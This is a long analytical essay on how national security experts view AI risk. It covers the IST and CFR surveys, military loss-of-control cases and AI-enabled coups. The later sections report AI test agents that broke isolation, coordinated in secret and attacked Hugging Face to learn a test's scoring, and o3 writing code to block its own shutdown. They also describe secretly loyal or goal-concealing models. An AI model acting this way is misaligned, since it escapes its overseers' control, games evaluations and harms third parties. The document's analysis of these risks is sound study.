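The report describes the result inconsistently. Its executive summary attributes the 61 percent to "those who answered both questions". But its discussion of the findings says that most experts believe "actual levels of risk right now already exceed their own personal threshold", and a chart heading in the appendix says roughly the same. Both are wrong, because 25 out of 56 isn't a majority and the question was about 2050, not the present. The press release opens with "a majority of national security experts"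 and doesn't mention the 56.

Even the correct figure doesn't directly measure how worried respondents are. A respondent who puts the risk at 2 percent but would accept less than 1 percent is over their limit, while one who puts it at 15 percent but would accept 20 percent is under theirs. A third of all respondents set their limit below 1 percent, so fairly small estimates were enough to exceed many people's limits.

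People over their limit in effect said that leading in AI isn't worth the risk they foresee, but they don't necessarily want a halt. They could think an American halt would do nothing to reduce the risk, because other countries would continue. The survey has no published result on whether anyone should prohibit or postpone superintelligence, so we can't tell from it how many practitioners agree with Browne or with the statement that Mullen signed.

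### What they would forbid

IST also asked which uses of AI should be off-limits to prevent escalation or large-scale harm. One option was autonomous control of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn, order and direct nuclear forces.

| Proposed red line for AI | Support |
|---|---|
| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| Controlling NC3 autonomously | 89% |
| Starting military action that could trigger escalation between states | 70% |
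| Conducting cyber operations autonomously | 67% |
| Escalating operations autonomously | 65% |
| Using lethal force without human authorisation | 56% |
| Mass surveillance | 52% |

Respondents do agree about nuclear decisions, but this is an easy position to take because, as Shanahan and Reiner note, American policy already keeps AI away from launch decisions. Support falls as the proposed limits come closer to things armed forces might want to do. The 44 percent who didn't back a red line on lethal force don't necessarily favour autonomous weapons in general. Some may want exceptions for missile defence, where a human has no time to approve each shot. IST also showed everyone the options in the same order, which can favour those near the top.

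Mass surveillance came last, though a narrow majority still opposed it. It is the only item in the table that is mainly about protecting citizens from their own government. Before the survey opened, a senator had proposed a bill to limit the Pentagon's use of AI to spy on Americans. A group that worried mostly about concentrated power would probably have ranked mass surveillance higher.

The 42 people who answered the nuclear questions were wary of AI in nuclear command, control and communications even when humans keep the final decision. Half thought the risks outweighed the benefits, 21 percent were positive, and the rest were neutral or mixed. The dangers they ranked highest were faulty AI recommendations and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it, especially when time is short. They most feared a false warning that leads to an unintended launch.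 Several also worried that a weak nuclear state might automate its retaliation to make up for a vulnerable arsenal. Some were willing to trust simpler, traceable software in these systems but not large language models, because operators would have no time to check a model's output.

Across the whole sample, 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 10 percent were against and 17 percent were uncertain. Most of the 14 people who chose "Other" gave conditional support. But when IST asked what would reduce catastrophic risk, international coordination came last, with 44 percent rating it effective. Model testing came first, at 79 percent in one part of the report and 74 percent in another. Many practitioners therefore seem to want treaties without expecting much from them, and to have more faith in testing.

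### Speed, safety and autonomous systems

Respondents favoured safety over speed by a very small margin, which the foreword describes as a balance "already tilted toward caution". The largest group, 38 percent, chose a balanced approach, while 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed, a difference of about three people. The difference is clearer at the extremes, where 12 percent (about 13 people) strongly prioritised safety and 2 percent (about 2 people) strongly prioritised speed.

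In a question closer to superintelligence, IST asked which combination of autonomy (high or low) and purpose (general or narrow) developers should prioritise in AI systems. High autonomy with a narrow purpose and low autonomy with a general purpose each drew 28 percent of respondents. Another 22 percent chose low autonomy with a narrow purpose, and only 10 percent chose high autonomy with a general purpose.

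A superintelligent agent would be that last kind of system, so the 10 percent is probably the survey's best evidence that practitioners are uncomfortable with what the leading AI companies are trying to build. But it reflects priorities, and someone who would spend the next dollar on narrow tools might still let a company build the general system with its own money.

### Doubts about their own government

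Most respondents were more afraid of people using AI against the United States than of AI disobeying its owners. Seventy-two percent ranked adversarial misuse, such as making biological or cyber weapons, among their top three threats, and 51 percent ranked automated disinformation among them. The most common fear about military uses was that AI would speed up decisions until commanders could no longer keep up, which 62 percent put in their top three. Fifty-four percent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 percent expected AI to lower it.

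The practitioners doubted that their institutions could cope with AI threats. When asked for the most significant gaps in defending against them, 59 percent chose speed of response and 48 percent chose legal and regulatory frameworks. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others complained that senior officials lack technical knowledge and that the government has no independent way to test AI, so it has to trust the companies that sell it. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, highlighted this inability to check companies' claims as a key finding.

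This dependence affects who would control a superintelligence. A defence department that can't evaluate a system has only formal authority over it, because it relies on the supplier to explain what the system can do and when it is safe to use. One respondent warned that companies could use the government's ignorance to shape policy for profit. But IST published no results on who should command a superintelligence or who should be able to overrule that person, so the survey covers concentrated power only indirectly.

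### The foreword and the launch

Shanahan and Reiner build their foreword around Andy Marshall, a Pentagon strategist who spent decades arguing that the worst strategic error is to misjudge your own institution's capacity to adapt. They take the survey as evidence of that error because, in their view, practitioners already understand the risks of AI but their institutions haven't acted on that understanding.

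They advise the AI companies to build the capacity for testing and evaluation instead of putting everything into the race for more capable models. They argue that if experts can't agree on whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered, the companies face more uncertainty than they have publicly admitted. That inference is fair, because the even split over warning signs and the wide range of answers on control show that experienced people have no shared basis for a judgment, even though the results don't establish which camp is right.

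The paper goes too far in saying that this community has reached a verdict, one it has "largely gotten right". A survey of opinions can't show that the opinions are correct. It also isn't clear that the community has reached a verdict, at least on loss of control, where half the answers fall outside a range 60 percentage points wide.

IST presented the results in a webinar on 2 September, with a keynote by Jim Mitre of RAND. Reiner called them an unprecedented look at how America's national security leadership sees AI, which is a strong claim for a group recruited through contacts. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute gave a better reason to value the survey. She said her organisation had found it very difficult to reach people in national security, whereas IST had included many who still serve in government.

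Some of the panel's remarks don't match the data. Mauro reports that Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was surprised that 70 percent thought AI "already meaningfully increases" the risk of biological weapons. Only 33 percent thought so, and another 37 percent expected it within two to three years. Only 25 people answered the questions on chemical and biological weapons, so the 33 percent is about eight people. The press release similarly misstates the cybersecurity result, giving 93 percent as the share who favoured mandatory regulation. That was the share who favoured some form of standard, and only 26 percent chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors.

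Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, proposed that policymakers get AI cyber tools to poorly funded defenders such as water utilities, raise AI in talks with China, and work out what the executive branch can do without waiting for Congress. In the published extracts, he didn't ask for a ban on superintelligence. IST continued the discussion in October at a meeting of people from industry, government and research (Verman and Karlen, 2026, *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey*).

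### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign policy think tank, ran a survey of the foreign policy establishment at almost the same time. It emailed its members and a network of partner institutes abroad. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, of which 237 covered every section. Among those who gave their details, 84 percent were based in North America, 41 percent were 65 or older, and 12 percent, fewer than 30 people, worked in a national government.

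CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, took 10 to 12 minutes, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for the project. It covers who will hold AI power in 2035, which IST largely left out, but has no question on superintelligence or the probability of a catastrophe.

Respondents predicted how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI, on a scale from two or three to dozens. Forty-six percent leaned towards few actors and 54 percent towards many, with only 10 percent near the middle. Brandt and Segal suggest that this split may reflect a disagreement about whether better AI will keep requiring more computing power, which few can afford. More than 60 percent thought that nationalising a leading AI company would concentrate capabilities further. This is a drawback of nationalisation, which Beall would accept if necessary.

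Respondents agreed more about governance. Over 80 percent expected international rules on AI to be more fragmented than coherent, and only 5 percent thought domestic institutions would keep pace with the technology. Three quarters expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states, and nearly 70 percent thought AI companies would gain the most. Respondents also believed that putting AI into military systems makes war between great powers more likely, which broadly matches what IST's practitioners said about China. If a binding treaty came, it would most likely begin with an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

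CFR's summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, also overstates one result. Brandt and Segal write in it that more than 70 percent see a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change. CFR had asked how far each of seven events would shift respondents' estimates if it happened. More than 70 percent said an accident would make governance more coherent, which doesn't mean that they think an accident is likely or expect it to happen first.

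Unlike IST, CFR broke down an important answer by type of respondent. Of the 65 people aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected AI capabilities to stay concentrated, compared with 32 percent of the 95 who were 65 or older. If CFR's members were mostly in their forties, CFR would probably have reported that experts expect a few actors to control the most advanced AI. IST's respondents may be similarly divided, for example between generals and diplomats, but IST reports their forecasts and their limits on risk only for the whole group.

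## Loss of control as officials understand it

Half of the practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33 percent or higher, but they may not all have meant the same thing. Some people use "loss of control" for an AI system that acts against the people running it. Others mean that commanders still sign every decision but can no longer check what they are signing, or that an institution has relied on a machine for so long that its staff can't do the work without it. Only a fairly capable system could act against its operators, but the other two situations can arise with ordinary software and busy people. In 2026, a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship nearly led American forces to board it.

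### Grades of severity

Armed forces already used the phrase "loss of control" in several ways. The Loss of Control Playbook from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that American defence documents use it for an enemy seizing a nuclear weapon, the theft of information, mishaps in air combat and interference with command and control (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025).

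Definitions written for AI don't agree either. Under a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a system is out of control if it operates beyond the scope its operators intended. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, is much stricter, requiring that people have "no clear path to regaining control". A RAND report on emergency preparedness falls between them, describing human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. So an official who warns of loss of control could mean an AI office assistant that acts outside its intended scope or a loss of control that nobody can reverse.

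Stix and colleagues propose grading events instead of looking for one definition. They grade each event by severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain, and it falls below the economic threshold that the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies use to identify national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can still contain it, perhaps by sacrificing a great deal. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, and their example is human extinction.

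These grades help distinguish a brief disruption from a national emergency, but they have gaps. The researchers plotted 12 scenarios from the literature and used economic impact as a stand-in for both scales. An AI that copied itself onto thousands of foreign computers and then did nothing would cost very little, so it would presumably score low on persistence even though nobody could recall it. The researchers also left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity as too uncertain, so there is no obvious grade for a world in which people survive but no longer decide anything important.

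### Someone has to answer for the order

In a military chain of command, a named person answers for every order, even when other people or machines supplied the information behind it. A US Navy inquiry into a friendly-fire incident illustrates this. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook several American fighter jets for missiles launched by the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, and fired at two of them. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile struck. The investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, but they still judged his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Washington Times, 2025).

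The playbook's grades measure damage, whereas command is about authority, so an incident can be minor by one standard and serious by the other. If an AI agent diverted a surveillance drone for an hour without permission and returned it undamaged, that would be a trivial deviation on the playbook's scales. An officer would take it far more seriously because the aircraft flew without orders. Conversely, a massacre that a general knowingly orders does great harm but involves no loss of control.

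Putting a name on an order is much easier than making sure that the named person could have decided differently. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes this point in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, saying that operators who cannot understand an AI or reliably override it "are not truly in control". Their position differs from that of a captain who misreads a radar picture, because the captain had the chance to read it correctly.

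### How speed empties approval

Commanders value AI largely because it is fast. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said during the war with Iran that AI tools can turn work that took hours or days "into seconds", according to Goldstein in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system sends an officer 60 recommendations an hour, and that each takes five minutes to check against the original evidence. The officer can check only 12 an hour, so the other 48 go through unchecked under the officer's name. Checking all 60 would take five officers. If an upgrade raises the output to 600 an hour, the unit would need 50 officers to check them all, while a single officer would have six seconds for each.

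Human control can be lost without anyone deciding to remove the human. An officer reads every recommendation when the system is new and its output is small, but starts to sample as the volume grows. If the system is right 98 percent of the time, an officer who checks 12 recommendations an hour will find a mistake about once every four hours. Checking begins to look like a waste of time, even though the recommendations the officer doesn't read contain roughly one mistake an hour.

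Pilots and planners then come to expect quick approval, so an officer who stops to read before signing holds everybody up and has to explain the delay, while one who signs right away doesn't have to explain anything. The analysts who used to assemble the evidence by hand move to other jobs, so an officer who wants a second opinion has only the system's own summary to consult. The officer still has the legal authority to refuse but no longer has independent grounds for doing so.

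Suppose an officer can check only 12 of a system's 60 recommendations. If the other 48 go ahead unchecked, human control over them is a formality. If they lapse, the officer keeps control and the commander can see that they are going unused, so the commander has to find more checkers or accept a slower tempo. The officer could also save the 12 checks for the recommendations with the most at stake, which works as long as the system describes the stakes correctly. If it has listed a school as a barracks, the school will look like a routine target.

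Judging by figures from the war, the pace of strikes alone probably does not make it impossible to check targets. Software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours and helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, Air Force Times reports, citing The Washington Post. That is about 42 targets an hour. At five minutes each, four officers on duty around the clock could check them all. But five minutes may be far too little. If it takes two hours to find recent imagery and call the agency that holds the file, checking the same day's targets would require more than 80 officers around the clock.

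On 28 February an American strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed 157 people, according to United Nations investigators. Central Command had reportedly used old intelligence that did not show the school. A central question for the inquiries was whether a human had verified the target. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials blamed people for the strike. Investigators found that someone had missed an analyst's note and that computer systems had not shared data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The military's internal review also found too much reliance on Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Western Journal.

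These accounts are compatible. Relying too much on a machine is a human failing, and a faster machine makes it more likely. A careful checker might have found the missed note, but only with access to the system that held it.

The argument against insisting on human checks is that humans are often wrong too. In 2021 Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, cited an analysis of civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan, which attributed about half the cases it examined to misidentified targets. He argued that AI could save civilian lives if it became better than people at identifying targets. In that case, acting on the 48 unread recommendations might be safer than having a tired officer skim them first.

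Work's argument is about accuracy, but a commander using an accurate system may still be unable to explain why a particular building was on the list. Someone also has to establish that the machine is more accurate in the current war, rather than in earlier trials, and the only way to do that is to check many of its recommendations properly.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN that September, quoting a source who said the report "almost started a war". Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises CNN's account, reports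 that armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that an analyst had prepared it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The boarding did not go ahead.

Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that an analyst at a special operations command asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which had come from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and reached the false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

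The story relies on anonymous sources, four of whom described the preparations to board. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* notes that CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The difference may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". The Western Journal attributes the account to the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name, but Hindustan Times says neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command has issued a statement.

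The chatbot's error started the trouble, but language models often make errors, and an intelligence service that uses them should expect some. The analyst's second use of AI, to turn the answer into a standard report, was probably more dangerous. An experienced officer knows to be suspicious of a raw chatbot answer, but the report looked like the work of trained people who had compared their sources. Its readers had learned over many years to trust that format, and nothing on the page showed that the usual reason for trusting it no longer applied. The government also had no single standard for verifying what these tools produce. Intelligence experts told CNN that different agencies use different tools under different rules.

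Justin Lynch, senior director for defence at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, regards the episode as misuse of a tool. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the chatbot was not designed for choosing targets. He is right about the analyst's part in it, since the chatbot answered a question badly but did not act against anyone.

The commanders acted on a report that came in the normal format through normal channels, so "misuse" doesn't describe what they did. Until someone asked how the analyst had produced the report, they were making a decision that could have led to war without knowing what evidence they had. This was empty approval, and it ended only because someone checked in time. On the playbook's scales, the episode barely counts as a deviation because nobody was hurt, though a clash with China could have raised it a grade or two.

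The late check should also worry anyone who wants faster decisions. It came shortly before the planned boarding, during preparations that still took human crews time. If AI had sped up the preparations as much as it sped up the analysis, officials might not have learned about the chatbot until after the boarding.

### Forgetting how to work without the machine

An institution can also lose control more slowly, by letting its people's skills decay. The Navy's inquiry into the Gettysburg offers a limited example. Its report largely faulted the sailors in the ship's combat information centre for being poorly trained and relying too much on technology, according to Fine Day Radio's *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign*. But the published findings concern one crew and do not blame AI, and the sailors may never have learned the skills in the first place.

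Intelligence services may be more exposed. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, already uses AI to scan the images it collects for guns and to search suspects' messages for phrases that reveal a plot. Nobody could review all of that material by hand, so the service isn't simply replacing people who once did the job. But if it stops training officers to recognise coded phrases, it will eventually have nobody who can tell when the software starts missing them.

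Dependence also makes an AI system harder to shut down. A defence ministry might have full legal authority and the technical means to turn off its logistics AI, but if no one remembers how to supply an army without it, turning it off would do as much damage as an enemy could. The ministry would then put up with behaviour it would never have accepted at the start.

Stix and colleagues expect something similar for society as a whole. They think economic and strategic pressure will lead people to give AI systems more access and authority, until the systems have enough of both to cause a loss of control if anything goes wrong. They call this a "state of vulnerability" and think society will probably reach it. After that, people could only try to prevent the events that would set off a loss of control, using tests, monitoring and emergency plans that would have to work every time. Their argument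 is theoretical, and they don't put a probability on any particular disaster.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest public evidence of AI systems acting against their operators comes from July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, OpenAI found four days later that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then moved to contain them.

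METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published its own investigation the same month. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated. METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

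The agents attacked a real company in order to pass a test that the company was not part of. They did not need a grudge or an ambition to do this. That is not very reassuring for a defence ministry, because agents it had trained to win war games might have a similar reason to attack the umpires' computers.

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would count the attack as loss of control, because the agents went beyond the scope that OpenAI intended. The attack would not meet the Singapore Consensus definition, since OpenAI could still regain control. On the playbook's scales it was probably a deviation. Apart from the harm it did, the attack matters because the agents' isolation was a safeguard that failed, and because OpenAI did not work out that the attackers were its own agents until a week after the attack ended.

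The playbook recommends a similar safeguard. Because nobody can yet predict what a model will try to do, Stix and colleagues advise operators to restrict where it runs, what it can reach, and what it may do without asking. For example, they advise granting only the permissions a task needs and thinking through everything that each connection might make possible. The July attack supports this advice, because the agents could not have attacked a company they couldn't reach. It also shows that the advice is hard to follow, even for a leading developer running a test designed to study dangerous behaviour.

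A government would have had trouble responding that week. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise put a mock National Security Council through an AI crisis. A real council meeting on 17 July would not have known whether the attackers were a foreign intelligence service, a criminal gang or an American company's test. Retaliation might be an appropriate response to an attack by a foreign service, but a terrible one to a test that had got out of hand.

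### What the head of MI5 has said

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, is one of the few serving intelligence chiefs who have spoken publicly about AI escaping human control. He first did so at length on 16 October 2025, in his annual threat update, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025). He spent most of the speech on terrorism and hostile states and turned to AI near the end, as "one last risk". After describing how terrorists and states already use AI, he said that MI5 also needed to examine future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

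McCallum hedged this heavily. He called himself a tech optimist on the whole and said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". He said AI "may never 'mean' us harm", but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. The Independent (2025) reported that British spies had begun work on tackling rogue AI, but McCallum's claim was a little weaker. He said people would expect MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be "thinking deeply" about what defending the country might require.

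McCallum went further on 13 October 2026, saying that besides people misusing AI, there were risks from AI itself, "what those working in the field call the alignment problem", as LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports. Humans have never faced an actor that can out-think them, and he thought the possibility deserved the serious attention it was getting, including inside MI5.

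He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre at MI5's headquarters. Its assessments are meant to "separate the bluster from the realities", according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*. It is the third such centre at MI5, after those for terrorism and state threats, and it draws on the AI Security Institute, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. The government, not the centre, will decide how to respond to the threats, according to *الاستخبارات البريطانية ستؤدي دورًا رئيسيًا في مواجهة تهديدات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report by the Egyptian outlet El Balad based on Politico's coverage. McCallum said one purpose was to stop departments from issuing conflicting assessments.

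A permanent centre is better evidence of official concern than a paragraph in a speech. But the centre also covers misuse, so its existence doesn't show how much MI5 worries about AI that nobody controls. McCallum said the misuse he gave the most weight to was AI's potential to help with existing or new biological weapons, which has not happened yet. The American practitioners also ranked misuse by adversaries first. Neither speech is an argument for banning superintelligence. McCallum wants his service to understand the risk, and leaves policy to ministers.

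MI5 has specialist teams that study how Britain's adversaries might act over the next five years, and they have noticed those time frames shrinking as AI advances. McCallum said his responsibility was now to push the service to change faster than people usually like to, according to El Balad. That may well be necessary, but it can also lead an organisation to adopt tools before its staff have learned to check them.

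### The objection that software has no will

Some critics think talk of rogue machines is a distraction. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, the journalist Biddle (2026) objects that people who read about OpenAI and Anthropic software breaking into other companies' networks attributed bad intentions to it, which he says no computer has ever had. He compares the tests to a guided missile that veers off course after humans have launched it. He sees the real danger in the case of the Chinese ship, which arose while a person was directly supervising the AI. Ynet reports that CNN drew a similar lesson from the case. Lynch is more hopeful and sees AI as a probabilistic tool that trained people can use well in the right setting. Together these points suggest that armed forces can manage AI as they manage other dangerous machines.

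The point about intentions is probably right, but it doesn't rule out a loss of control. McCallum had already granted that AI may never mean any harm. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from malfunction, and they argue that malfunctions could still cause a loss of control even if researchers had completely solved alignment. The chatbot that misread the manifest had no hostile intent towards China, but the boarding could still have led to a war.

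The ship case supports the claim that people can manage such systems, because the remedies are simple and familiar. Analysts could label anything a chatbot wrote, and somebody could check the original manifest before aircraft take off. But managing these systems is harder at scale, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to give three million people access to AI models. If each of them asked one question a day, and only one answer in a million led to a report like the one about the ship, there would be three such reports every day.

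The Hugging Face case is harder for the sceptics. Biddle's comparison with a missile works well for blame, since people at OpenAI built the agents, started the test and failed to isolate them, but it is less useful for prevention. Engineers can fix the fault in a stray missile's guidance, and later missiles will not adapt to get around the fix. The agents found a way of working together that no one had planned for, and more capable agents might find one that OpenAI has not thought to block. Bacteria also adapt without having a will, and doctors have to plan for their resistance to antibiotics.

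Still, OpenAI moved to contain its agents, and the US military stopped its boarding party. Engineers usually make systems safer by learning from failures that people survive. Like Browne, Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, doubted that this would be possible with the most advanced AI. Goldstein recounts that in his last book, written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, Kissinger warned against relying on trial and error when there may be only one trial.

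Whether Kissinger was right depends on whether a future system could stop people from correcting it after its first serious failure. In a 2025 stress test that Goldstein describes, OpenAI's o3 model wrote code to block an attempt to shut it down, which hints at this possibility. But that was a test, and neither of the 2026 cases involved a system that people couldn't stop.

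## Concentrated power: who would command a superintelligence

Even if a superintelligence always followed orders, it would matter a great deal who gave them. More effective controls would give more power to whoever operated them, so the research that might reassure Browne about machines escaping human control would not settle who should command them.

The two dangers can also occur together. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that someone might seize power with AI systems that were only pretending to be loyal. The coup could succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves.

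### Three possible holders

A state could use superintelligence to dominate other states, and the checks on it would include rival armies, alliances and nuclear weapons. A government, or a faction inside it, could use the technology against its own citizens, whose protection depends on courts, elections, journalists and the reluctance of soldiers and civil servants to do terrible things. Or a company could use it to gain power over governments, which is normally prevented by regulators, competitors and the company's lack of an army.

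People who worry about one of these holders may be comfortable with another. Beall, the former Pentagon official, wants his own country to lead in AGI and would accept nationalising the industry. Nationalisation would stop a company from dominating the government but would give the company's power to the president. One kind of power can also turn into another. Davidson and colleagues argue that if the leading country in AI were far enough ahead, a successful coup there could give the coup's leaders effective control over the rest of the world.

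### The argument for worrying

The fullest version of the argument comes from researchers, not officials. In a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as hacking, strategic planning and weapons research. They think such AI is plausible within five to ten years but concede that it is far beyond what existed when they wrote in April 2025.

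They start from the idea that this AI could give its holder a decisive advantage, largely because so many copies could run at once. They use an estimate that the largest AI company will have enough chips by 2030 to perform about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI becomes as efficient as the brain, those chips could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies. Because each copy could work around the clock, they would be equivalent to 5 million to 50 billion human workers, compared with the roughly 20 million people who work in research and development worldwide.

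The top of that range would be overwhelming. The bottom equals a quarter of the world's present research workforce, which would be remarkable for one company to own but not obviously enough to overpower a major state. Davidson and colleagues think the upper end is more likely, partly because they expect AI to become more efficient than the brain. But the top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom, so the estimate is of limited use to a defence ministry.

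Even dictators have needed others to fight, govern and produce for them, and those people can refuse, whether or not they are soldiers. When Shanahan ran the Pentagon's Maven project, many Google employees protested against their company's part in it (Fortune, 2026). If AI did the work of soldiers and engineers, a leader would no longer need their consent. Strikes would lose their force for the same reason, and after a coup the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped.

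Davidson and colleagues note that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that 10 soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. If ten people can be enough, needing people isn't much of an obstacle to a coup. But those coups succeeded because the rest of the army didn't intervene. In mature democracies, few soldiers attempt coups because they expect their colleagues to defend the constitution. The most important check may therefore be the thousands of soldiers who would intervene. A plotter with AI would have to replace them, disable their equipment or convince them that it was already too late.

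Finally, Davidson and colleagues argue that existing oversight would act too slowly. Antitrust cases and new laws often take years, and when the paper was written, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. Davidson gives a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years. An inspector returning after four months would then find a system quite different from the one they last examined. But this is one researcher's forecast, and the argument is much weaker if progress stays near its present speed.

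### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. In the simplest, which they call singular loyalty, AI systems openly answer to one leader. This can begin without anyone planning a coup. In one of their examples, a country under threat from a rival hurries to buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists, reasonably, that the robots should obey their commander-in-chief. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order.

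A chief executive could tell the AI systems that do a company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, and a defence ministry could eventually buy drones that passed every test but still obeyed the executive. Researchers have built demonstration models that conceal their goals, but Davidson and colleagues say that such deception is currently basic and easy to discover. They expect it to become harder to find, especially if only people at the company under suspicion have good enough tools to look for it.

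To the ministry, such a drone would seem out of control, though it would be obeying someone perfectly. Engineers looking for accidental faults can usually trust the developer to help, but here the developer might be the culprit. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which auditors who could only question a model failed to find its hidden objective, while those who could also see its training data found it. So a ministry that wants to check for secret loyalties needs access that a company may refuse to give.

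The remaining route is exclusive access to the best systems, which a few officials or executives could keep to themselves on security grounds and use for planning, hacking or propaganda. This might not require any robots. In another of the paper's scenarios, most officers in a human army consult the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it. They use it to tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded, and nobody resists because each officer believes that everyone else has accepted it.

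### An unlawful order given to machines

American soldiers must obey lawful orders and disobey those they know, or should know, are unlawful. In April 2026, 72 former service secretaries and retired senior officers set out this duty in Protect Democracy's *Corrected Brief of Amici Curiae Former Service Secretaries, Retired Senior Military Officers*. They trace it to the Nuremberg trials, which rejected "I was following orders" as a defence. They also cite the appeal of William Calley, the lieutenant convicted over the 1968 massacre of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. The court held that an order is no defence if someone "of ordinary sense and understanding" would know it was illegal. A former military lawyer writes in the *Deccan Herald* that he told thousands of soldiers they had an obligation, not just a right, to refuse unlawful orders.

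Soldiers have stopped abuses by refusing to go along with them. At My Lai, Hugh Thompson, an army helicopter pilot, saw the killing from the air and landed several times to help the villagers, defying Calley. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, prosecutors say he ordered them to break in and open fire if necessary. Politicians and citizens blocked the way, and one young woman grabbed the barrel of a soldier's rifle. The soldiers did not fire, and within hours the Assembly voted to end martial law.

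Suppose a president gives a similar order to 100 soldiers, each with a 10 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about 1 in 38,000. The 10 percent figure is invented, and the real chance of everyone obeying would be higher because soldiers watch each other. But if 100 robots run copies of the same model and receive the same order, they may all make the same decision. In that case, if the model has a 10 percent chance of refusing, all 100 robots would obey nine times out of ten.

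Copying one model into every robot can also help. If the model reliably refused illegal orders, every robot would refuse them, whereas most commanders could not promise the same of their troops. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, describes a hypothetical "Thompson drone" that might intervene in a future massacre, as the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson did at My Lai.

It isn't clear that any army would buy a weapon that can refuse orders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *'I'm afraid I can't do that'* calls such weapons a "non-starter" because armies want machines that extend their will. It adds that a military intending to break the law would hardly want equipment that follows it. The International Committee of the Red Cross and others also object on principle that only humans can make legal judgments in war, since only humans can answer for them in court.

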